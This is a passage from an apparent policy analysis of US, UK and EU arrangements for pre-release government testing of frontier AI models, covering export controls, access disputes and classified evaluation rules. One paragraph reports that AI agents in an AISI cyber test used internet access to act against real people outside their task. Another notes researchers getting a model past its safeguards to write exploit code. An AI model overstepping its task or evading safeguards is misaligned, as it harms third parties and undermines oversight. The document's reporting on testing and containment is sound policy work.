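The agreements "support testing in classified environments". This could be necessary when the test itself is secret. To test whether a model can solve a particular problem in weapons design, an evaluator may need questions and answers that only people with a security clearance can read. That material cannot go on the company's ordinary servers, so the evaluator has to bring the model to it. NIST doesn't report whether such a test has taken place under the new agreements, nor does it mention sharing results with Britain.

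Microsoft also signed an agreement with AISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces it alongside the company's agreement with CAISI. Microsoft and CAISI are working on systematic ways to provoke unexpected behaviour and misuse, including shared datasets and procedures. The work with AISI examines how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them. It also covers how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations, a subject with little connection to national security.

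Microsoft's announcement does not commit CAISI and AISI to test the same model or share their results with each other, so Microsoft could become the main link between the two projects. It expects to apply what it learns from both to its products and to look for chances to use the lessons more broadly.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments tried to update their partnership in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* between them sets out the Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. Under one clause, CAISI and AISI are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards for AI models, improve understanding of the most advanced capabilities, and exchange staff. Their shared mission was now "secure AI innovation", whereas the 2024 summary had referred to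 "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

The deal creates no legal obligations and was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade agreement. That progress soon stalled, and in mid-December the United States suspended the deal after asking for concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, and that the British government wanted to resume talks promptly.

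Talks had restarted by February 2026. But *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that in late October the revival was still only partial and the deal's future uncertain. Negotiators had still not agreed on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

The suspension doesn't seem to have ended the institutes' partnership. The deal left existing agreements between the governments unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum did not depend on it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) still lists its American counterpart, under that body's newest name, as a partner in the institute's testing and research. The trade dispute may still have delayed the promised staff exchanges, since no published account describes one. Washington's willingness to suspend an agreement on AI research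 over food standards should also worry anyone who hopes to build a lasting arrangement on such a deal.

Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the British and American defence ministries were setting up a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure. It joins a taskforce in the British ministry with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Within days, Stan reported the White House's request to keep new models from AISI, so close defence ties evidently did not protect the institute's access.

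### Classified channels and British security agencies

CAISI and AISI may well exchange their most sensitive findings through the Five Eyes, but the published agreements don't establish that they do.

| Cooperation | What the published terms provide |
|---|---|
| CAISI and American developers, 2026 | Support for testing in classified environments |
| AISI and Canada's institute, 2026 | Five Eyes channels, where appropriate, for sensitive reporting |
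| AISI and Australia's institute, 2026 | Shared information on capabilities, with no mention of classified channels |
| AISI and CAISI, 2024 and 2025 | Information-sharing within national laws and contracts; no mention of classified channels |

Britain's clearest commitment to using Five Eyes channels for AI findings is with Canada, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If Britain planned this with Canada in October 2026, it could presumably do the same with the United States, the largest member. Australia is also a member, yet the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions only ordinary exchanges, so a missing reference to Five Eyes is weak evidence either way about what officials do in private. AISI's decision not to publish its biology results in 2024 is also weak evidence, because an institute can withhold dangerous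 findings without classifying them.

AISI's links to British security agencies are better documented, though the records mostly show practical help. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, supported this work, and AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October.

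Help of this kind makes AISI a safer place to send an unreleased model. It could also reassure American officials who worry about leaks, although the incident itself would have worried them more. The links to GCHQ probably also give AISI a better idea of what real attackers can do. But AISI's account concerns the security of its tests, and doesn't establish that GCHQ sees every result or that AISI's researchers receive American intelligence.

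### Whether either institute accepts the other's results

Neither institute is known to have formally accepted the other's results in place of its own. The British summary of the 2024 memorandum does not provide for this, and neither does the 2025 deal. The institutes do not license models, so they have no legal decisions to base on each other's tests. In their report on o1, the institutes also warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release.

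The two institutes could still rely on each other informally. For example, CAISI might skip a biology test if it knew AISI had already done a good one. The division of work with OpenAI in 2025 is consistent with such an arrangement, but equally consistent with each institute pursuing its own interests. In 2024, when both had access to the same model at the same time, they each used their own tasks to test its hacking and software skills.

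The White House's September request, since reversed, was only about the order of testing, but it suggests that officials did not see British tests as a substitute for their own. Britain's partnership with Canada mentions "recognition" of good security practices through common standards, which is different from accepting a test result. If the AI Office accepted AISI's results under the AI Act, it would go further than AISI's closest partner is known to have gone.

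## How Washington restricted foreign access to American models in 2026

Britain's partnership with CAISI did not protect its access to American models in 2026. In June the Commerce Department cut off all foreign access to two Anthropic models, and in September the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The June cutoff is much better documented, because reporters saw the government's letters and Anthropic published its own account. The September request was informal, and accounts of it rest mainly on unnamed officials, whose remarks newspapers often repeated second-hand.

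### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity. AISI, the US government and others spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release.

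Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to immediately stop exporting both models. The order required a licence before a foreign national in any country could use either model, and this applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Reports of the letter mention no exception for allies, so AISI's British staff apparently needed a licence just as a Chinese company did. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

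The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", a legal instrument for telling a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds: a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied that rule worldwide, although it is tied to specific countries.

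The department's authority to do this is doubtful. It had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to set aside the directive, but the government withdrew it within three weeks, so the legal question may remain open.

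Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write exploit code. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). If so, they saw a company in an allied country as a possible route to China, which helps explain why they made no exception for allies.

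Anthropic thought the reaction was disproportionate. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A senior White House official, however, told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

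The administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The directive may therefore reflect a quarrel with one company as much as a policy towards foreigners. Even so, the government chose a measure that cut off every ally, and it did not relent when they complained.

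### What the allies got

The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend after the directive lobbying for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials had indicated that they were more likely to relax the controls for everyone than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, which draws on the same Telegraph report. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) cites a New York Post report that the refusal extended to the whole G7.

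The EU was no worse off than Britain in this respect. It lost Anthropic's offer of access to Mythos within days of receiving it.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the block on Mythos 5 by dropping the licence requirement for organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor reported that more than 100 American institutions could use the model, including large companies and government agencies. A British engineer at a listed organisation could use Mythos 5 again, while the British government still needed a licence. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

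Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after this change. According to Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting a favorable assessment, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not mention AISI in connection with the new classifier, although AISI had helped test the original safeguards.

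The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the US government more early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help the government's evaluators.

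Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only to some American organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presumed that the EU would now regain its access, but ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September. The need for American agreement outlasted the export controls and probably caused some of that delay.

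OpenAI was under similar pressure. In late June two White House offices asked it to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "optimal". CNBC later reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding who could use both companies' restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays CNBC's report.

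### The order of events in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that comparable American organisations had received the model and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. According to Stan, Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to extend access to others. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

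Ruberry (2026) reported the news about Mythos 5.1 for Semafor on 9 September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. On 24 September, Politico attributed the White House request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

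| Date in 2026 | Event | Original outlet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a prior AISI test | Financial Times |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI has tested | ITPro, quoting the Cabinet Office on the test |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI release three more models | ITPro |
| 24 September | News emerges of the White House request | Politico |
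| 25 September | A British official confirms the request | Bloomberg |
| 11 October | News emerges of the reversal | The Telegraph |

Some later accounts say the request came before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that an order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of the Telegraph's story, dates the request to late September but also says Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 in response. These dates can't all be right, because Anthropic had withheld the model by the beginning of September.

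The White House may have made the request some weeks before Politico heard of it. If it wanted to keep the three models of 22 September from AISI until American agencies had tested them, it presumably asked before they came out. The official cited by Politico also described the request as existing policy, and the newspaper reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's decision to give Astra to AISI at about the same time is only weak evidence against an early request, because US agencies might already have finished with Astra, leaving OpenAI free to share it.

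The arrangement left over from June could also explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was already giving its Mythos models to American organisations first and consulting the government before it added others. It could have applied the same practice to AISI without a new request. This explanation fits Anthropic's announcement well and seems more likely, but the company has not publicly explained its decision.

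### How far the reversal went

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its objection after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. It said AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Politico's report of the request had not named Google DeepMind. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the change, according to The Straits Times. Other outlets mostly repeated the Telegraph, so their articles do not independently confirm the reversal.

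Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI may have lost access to some models earlier, and it had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, almost six weeks before the Telegraph's story.

According to the October reports, AISI was promised access, but they did not name a model it had received under the new arrangement. It is therefore unclear from them whether AISI later got Mythos 5.1 or tested the next models before their release. A pre-release test of a named model would be better evidence that access had been restored, particularly if Anthropic supplied the model, because OpenAI was still sharing at least Astra at the start of September.

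As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the reversal also left AISI dependent on the companies' goodwill, and only legislation would change that. But a British law would be of limited use against an American export order, because a company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

### American testing first

Other events that summer support the official's claim that there is a standing rule that American testing comes first. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government frontier models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Later that month, OpenAI received the request about GPT-5.6, and Anthropic promised more early access. Having just arranged to see new models early, the government might well want to see them before anyone else.

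The rule does not fit everything that happened. AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so British testing did not always depend on American testing. Comparable American organisations had Mythos 5.1 before 1 September, but AISI apparently still lacked it more than three weeks later. If the order of testing was the only concern, AISI should have received the model once the Americans had finished, unless their review was unusually slow.

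The security benefit is also uncertain. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If so, keeping a model from AISI for a few weeks only slightly reduces the risk of theft. The delay does give American agencies more time to repair their own systems, which was the official's stated aim.

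In September, officials probably wanted American testing to come first, though they seem to have treated this as a preference they could drop. Such a rule would only inconvenience the EU, while AISI would lose more. The AI Office's right to examine a model begins when the model reaches the EU market, so an American review that ended before then would not reduce the Office's legal access. The EU would lose time if the review delayed the European launch, or if the EU had negotiated early access of its own.

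### A protectionist turn

IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies. Keegan McBride similarly predicts that AISI's access will not last. Washington's actions in June lend considerable support to both views. It treated allies like any other foreigners, refused Britain's request for an exemption and let American institutions back in first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, suggests that the directive may be only the beginning of such restrictions.

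Washington's behaviour looks more like its control of sensitive military technology, which it releases abroad when it trusts the recipient and the safeguards, than like protectionism. Protectionism usually shields domestic companies from foreign competitors, whereas the directive deprived an American company of its customers and American customers of their model. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide by July, and ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in the same month that AISI lacked access to 5.1. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

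This would be the most serious possibility for the EU. If American law stopped a developer from exporting a model, the model would probably never reach the EU market, and the AI Office would have no clear right to examine it. A new directive could also apply to a model already on sale in Europe, as the June directive did to Fable 5. The Commission could then demand access under Article 92 while the Commerce Department forbade the company from granting it without a licence. Nobody has had to resolve this conflict, because the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect in June.

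Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch", Sobhan reports, and argued that the EU needed its own AI. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would have addressed part of the problem in June, when customers in allied countries lost access without warning. But the American government would have to give the guarantee, and it would offer little protection if it contained an exception for national security.

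### A dispute settled between allies

The Telegraph's account suggests that the autumn disagreement was temporary and that private lobbying settled it in about two weeks. The British government had helped by not publicly criticising Anthropic when the company withheld Mythos 5.1.

Britain and the United States still disagreed about AI regulation. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer, wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards, while Trump thought that American developers should largely regulate themselves. Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The administration apparently restored AISI's access anyway, which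 is mildly encouraging for the EU because it suggests that Washington does not require a partner to share its views on regulation. However, Britain had not given AISI any power to enforce Britain's views against American companies.

Lobbying failed completely in June, when the US government was acting on a suspected security problem, but worked in October, when no comparable emergency was reported. Britain may therefore have enough influence to regain access in normal times but not to keep it during an emergency, when AISI's results would be most useful. Public accounts of the October settlement include no US promise not to restrict access again.

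If the allies settled the matter between themselves, the EU gained little directly. Britain asked Washington to restore access that AISI had used for two years, while the EU had no regular pre-release access to recover. It would have to negotiate its own access or hope that AISI could pass on some results.

### Whether any of this applied to the EU

The June directive applied to the EU because it covered every foreign national. Reports of the September request mention only the British institute. Reuters' summary of the Politico story, published in Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), refers more broadly to securing US systems before "partners" receive the models. Those partners could include European bodies, which could also be affected if the policy applied to every new frontier model, as the official claimed. But neither remark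 shows that the White House asked the companies to withhold anything from the AI Office or ENISA. It may not have needed to, because neither body was known to be testing American models before release.

Accounts of Washington's reversal likewise mention only Britain. In early September, neither AISI nor ENISA had Mythos 5.1. If the reversal allowed Anthropic to give the model to AISI, it did not necessarily allow the company to give it to ENISA.

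## Whether secrecy rules prevent sharing test results with the EU

The AI Office may be unable to get a test result because a government has classified it, or because the developer supplied the model on condition that the testers keep their findings confidential. Neither restriction affects the many results that AISI publishes. But since June 2026 the American government has classified part of its own testing.

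### What the order of 2 June 2026 made secret

The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up the voluntary scheme for early government access. It also gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

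Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will be covered. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't decline or contest the label, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

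Publishing a hacking test would show attackers which skills worry American agencies, and the tasks could end up in the training data of later models, making those models' scores unreliable. But keeping the test secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard independently. The AI Office would have a similar difficulty if Washington told it only that a model was covered, because it couldn't work out what the model had done without the tasks or the threshold.

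The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order doesn't classify tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or escapes human control, though other secrecy rules may apply to some of them. It also doesn't classify the developer's own test results.

Under the voluntary scheme, developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". If AISI counts as one of those partners, it gets the model after the American agencies do, as the White House asked in September. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which seem meant mainly to protect developers from leaks and carelessness by officials. These requirements could stop an American agency from passing on what it learned, but the order itself does not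 forbid companies from showing the same model to AISI or the AI Office. The order also cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models.

### How far the administration has carried it out

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the White House says it finalised the framework for the scheme on 1 August, the last day of the 60-day period. White House staff went through the framework with companies three days later. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

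The administration has not published the framework, so most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. Agencies must store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions close to the one they planned to release. Results from those versions would be more relevant to European users than results from an early version.

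Unlike the benchmark, the framework is not classified under the order. A White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, had sued four government offices on 1 September under freedom of information law for the framework and the names of the companies taking part.

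For the EU, the most important missing detail is whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios could not find out for its article *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

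OpenAI's conduct suggests that secrecy rules don't prevent sharing test results, or at least not always. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, about a month after the White House finalised the framework. If the framework did contain a ban, the October reversal reported in The Straits Times suggests that the administration could waive it.

Conner doubts that companies feel free to refuse what the administration asks. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the June export controls on Anthropic's models were an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, and it released the model broadly only after the administration had approved. The think tank is liberal and critical of the president, but the sequence of events supports Conner's point.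 Other developers saw Anthropic lose its customers overnight, so they may treat even an informal wish for silence as an order.

The NSA will probably hold more of the American evidence in future. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models" and was in extensive talks with leading developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). CAISI can now test in classified settings too, but it could share the results of its unclassified evaluations with the EU without any secrecy procedure. In one respect, the reported order to stop publishing therefore matters more to the EU than the classified benchmark, because it blocked the release of findings that nobody had declared secret. In its letter, Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", partly because CAISI's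 work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

### How governments share classified results

Governments that exchange classified information usually impose two rules in addition to requiring clearance and a need to know. Under originator control, the recipient needs the supplying government's consent before passing the information on. The recipient must also store and handle it in facilities that both sides consider secure.

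The EU and the United States agreed on rules for sharing classified information long before either tested AI models, signing their agreement in Washington on 30 April 2007 (United Nations, 2014). *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (Council of the European Union, 2007) defines "the EU" as the Council, its secretariat and the Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so American agencies already have a legal route for sending it classified findings, though the agreement doesn't oblige them to send anything.

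Suppose the NSA found that a model on sale in Europe could take over a certain type of industrial network, and classified the finding as SECRET. Before the NSA could share the finding, security authorities on both sides would have to agree that the recipient could protect it. The document would normally go to the Council's registry, which forwards such papers to the Commission and the member states. A warning meant for a few specialists in the AI safety unit could therefore reach 27 governments, which might discourage the US from sharing it. In exceptional cases, however, the agreement allows the sender to address information to specific officials through the registry of the Commission's security directorate.

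The AI Office would then need written American approval to release the finding further, for example to the developer. The definition of "the EU" doesn't include ENISA, the agency that actually has access to Mythos 5, so sharing the finding with ENISA would probably need approval too. Sharing it with contractors also needs approval, and they probably include many of the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model. Those experts and their premises would need clearance as well. Because the AI Office relies on outsiders for its testing, it would find classified results hard to use.

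Europe can sometimes benefit from a secret finding without receiving it. The June order also set up a clearinghouse through which American agencies and companies find software flaws and distribute patches. If the NSA's tests reveal a flaw in a widely used program, European users should get the patch when the program's maker publishes it, even if nobody tells the AI Office which model found the flaw.

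### Whether AI Office staff can be cleared

AI Office staff can hold security clearances. The EU's agreement with the United States requires anyone in the EU who needs access to information marked CONFIDENTIAL or higher to have a clearance first. The national security authority of an official's home country does the vetting, so Finland would vet a Finnish official in the AI safety unit. The Commission's security rules are part of a common system covering EU institutions, member states and anyone else who receives EU classified information. Neither the agreement nor that system excludes staff because they work for a regulator.

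The Office is legally eligible to receive the information, but it may not have enough vetted staff, a secure room or suitable computers. A report on a hacking test may include thousands of pages of transcripts that specialists need to search and rerun, so a paper summary would be of limited use. The agreement sets terms for electronic transmission only up to CONFIDENTIAL, and the internal networks that store such material must meet the sender's standards. The Commission should be able to clear a handful of evaluators, but vetting can take months, so it would have to start before it needed the information.

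### The agreement with Britain

Britain and the EU have a separate agreement on classified information, the Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021). They concluded it in 2020 alongside their trade treaty, and *Security and defence partnership between the European Union and the United Kingdom* still lists it as part of their security cooperation. Both sides recognise a "permanent need" to exchange classified information, according to the preamble in the European Union text. They must protect what they receive, but neither can force the other to share anything, according to the Danish version published by the Council of the European Union.

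If AISI classified one of its own test results, the British government could send it to the Commission without asking the other Five Eyes countries, because their custom of seeking consent protects information they supplied. If a British report included NSA intelligence, the government would need American consent to send that part, but it could remove the intelligence and send the rest. AISI's agreement with the developer could still prevent it from sharing even a purely British result.

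### Article 78 and companies' secrets

Much of what a developer gives its testers, such as the design of its safeguards, is commercially valuable but not classified. Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets the confidentiality rules for this material. It requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, along with national security interests and classified information. They may request only data that they strictly need, and they must secure it against attackers and delete it once they no longer need it.

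An essay on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for permitting "defensive opacity". It argues that the Act fails to distinguish publishing a secret from disclosing it in confidence to a regulator that is legally obliged to protect it. This seems too harsh on the AI Office's position since August, because the Office can now demand a model's source code and weights. But the distinction is useful, because a company may reasonably object to the online publication of a report on how to defeat its safeguards, and has much less reason to object to a few officials reading it.

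Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with relevant international and trade agreements. The Commission or member state involved must have a confidentiality arrangement with the regulator's country that guarantees adequate protection.

AISI doesn't need permission under Article 78 to send a report to the Commission. The article matters when the Commission wants to share information in return, such as details of an incident or part of a Model Report. AISI would probably expect it to do so, since cooperation may not last long if only one side supplies evidence.

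Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities", and neither AISI nor CAISI is one. On a strict reading, the Commission couldn't use this provision to send either of them confidential information, however good the arrangement. It could argue that the term covers any public body with an official role in assessing models, but a developer that disliked the exchange could easily object that neither body is a regulator. Britain's regulators, such as Ofcom, which oversees online safety, don't do AISI's kind of testing.

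It is also unclear whether the Commission has a suitable arrangement with either country. Its agreement with the United States on classified information would not be enough, because it protects only officially classified material, and a company's description of its safeguards normally isn't classified. The memorandum of understanding that Thurnherr and colleagues propose could include confidentiality terms and would be far quicker to negotiate than a treaty, though it wouldn't make AISI a regulator.

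A developer can avoid most of these problems by consenting to disclosure. Article 78 protects the developer's secrets, so the developer can let the Commission share them with AISI. It can also let AISI send its report to the AI Office, or forward the report itself if AISI agrees. A developer that has told both governments it welcomes outside scrutiny would find it awkward to refuse.

### What a regulator might do with a secret

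A tester might also worry that the AI Office would make too much use of the results it received. For example, AISI might tell the Office in confidence how it got round the safeguards of a model on sale in Europe. If the Office tried to fine the developer on this basis, the developer would want to see the evidence, and could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. AISI's methods might then be disputed in a lawsuit to which it was not a party, brought by a company whose next model it hoped to test.

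The Office can reduce this risk by using the report only as a lead. It could ask the developer for the relevant test logs under Article 91, or have its own experts repeat the test under Article 92. It would then rely on evidence that it had gathered itself and could disclose. This takes longer and requires people who can repeat the test, but the evidence would probably also hold up better in court.

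In addition, the EU may use American classified information only for the purpose for which the United States supplied it, unless Washington consents in writing to another. If the NSA sent a finding to help Europe protect its power grid, the Office couldn't cite it in a case against the developer without that consent. It is less clear whether the Office could use the finding to decide what to ask the developer. The Office would be wise to settle this with the Americans when it received the finding, because they might refuse permission once an American company was under investigation.

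A score from the classified benchmark would be particularly weak evidence. The company couldn't examine the tasks, and the Office might not have seen them either, so neither could properly argue about what the score meant. The score could still justify an urgent warning to hospitals or electricity companies, because they can install a patch without having to prove anything in court.

Publication is less of a danger, because the EU's law on public access to its documents has exceptions for public security and commercial interests, and institutions can release highly classified documents only with the originator's consent. Information could still travel further in other ways, since Article 78 doesn't affect authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, or duties to provide information under member states' criminal law. A prosecutor investigating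 a break-in by an AI agent might therefore ask for material that a tester had expected to stay with the Office.

### National agencies as a route

The American government could give its findings to a national agency instead of the AI Office. The 2007 agreement does not change any agreements between the United States and individual member states. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is an obvious candidate because a finding about a model's hacking skills would help the agency's existing work. France's INESIA, which evaluates AI models, would be a better match for the rest of AISI's research.

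Developers could also use this route. Anthropic began to when it discussed Mythos Preview with the BSI, but it did not give the agency the model to test. The BSI's head, Claudia Plattner, considered the possible sale of such tools an urgent matter for national and European security. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin nonprofit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for securing access to such models, according to The Decoder.

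These German and French agencies might not share what they learned with the EU. If the information came from a foreign government under originator control, they would need that government's permission to forward it. If they discovered it themselves by testing a model on loan, their contract with the developer might prevent them from sharing it. Even without such restrictions, Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Act also leaves national security to the member states, so a security agency that tests a model for its own government isn't doing the AI Office's work.

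Article 78 gives national bodies some protection, but less than originator control does. When a national authority gives the Commission confidential information about certain sensitive systems, such as those used by the police, the Commission must consult the authority before disclosing anything that would endanger national security. The authority can't veto the disclosure, however. The rule covers only the authorities that a country has appointed to apply the Act, which may not include its security agency or testing institute.

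A national agency could still help without handing over its secrets. The BSI could suggest that the AI Office ask a developer about a particular weakness, or lend the Office a security-cleared specialist for an evaluation. Such help would be useful, but it would depend on personal trust between officials and wouldn't give the Office a record to base a decision on. Smaller member states without such an agency would also have to hope that the larger ones told them about any danger.

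### Which barriers are legal and which are choices

| Barrier | Legal or a choice | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The American cyber benchmark and threshold are classified | Legal, under the president's order | The US government |
| The US framework for early access is unpublished | A choice | The White House |
| American classified findings need consent before they travel further | Legal, but giving consent is a choice | The US government |
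| Readers need clearance and secure facilities | Legal | The Commission and member states, by arranging them |
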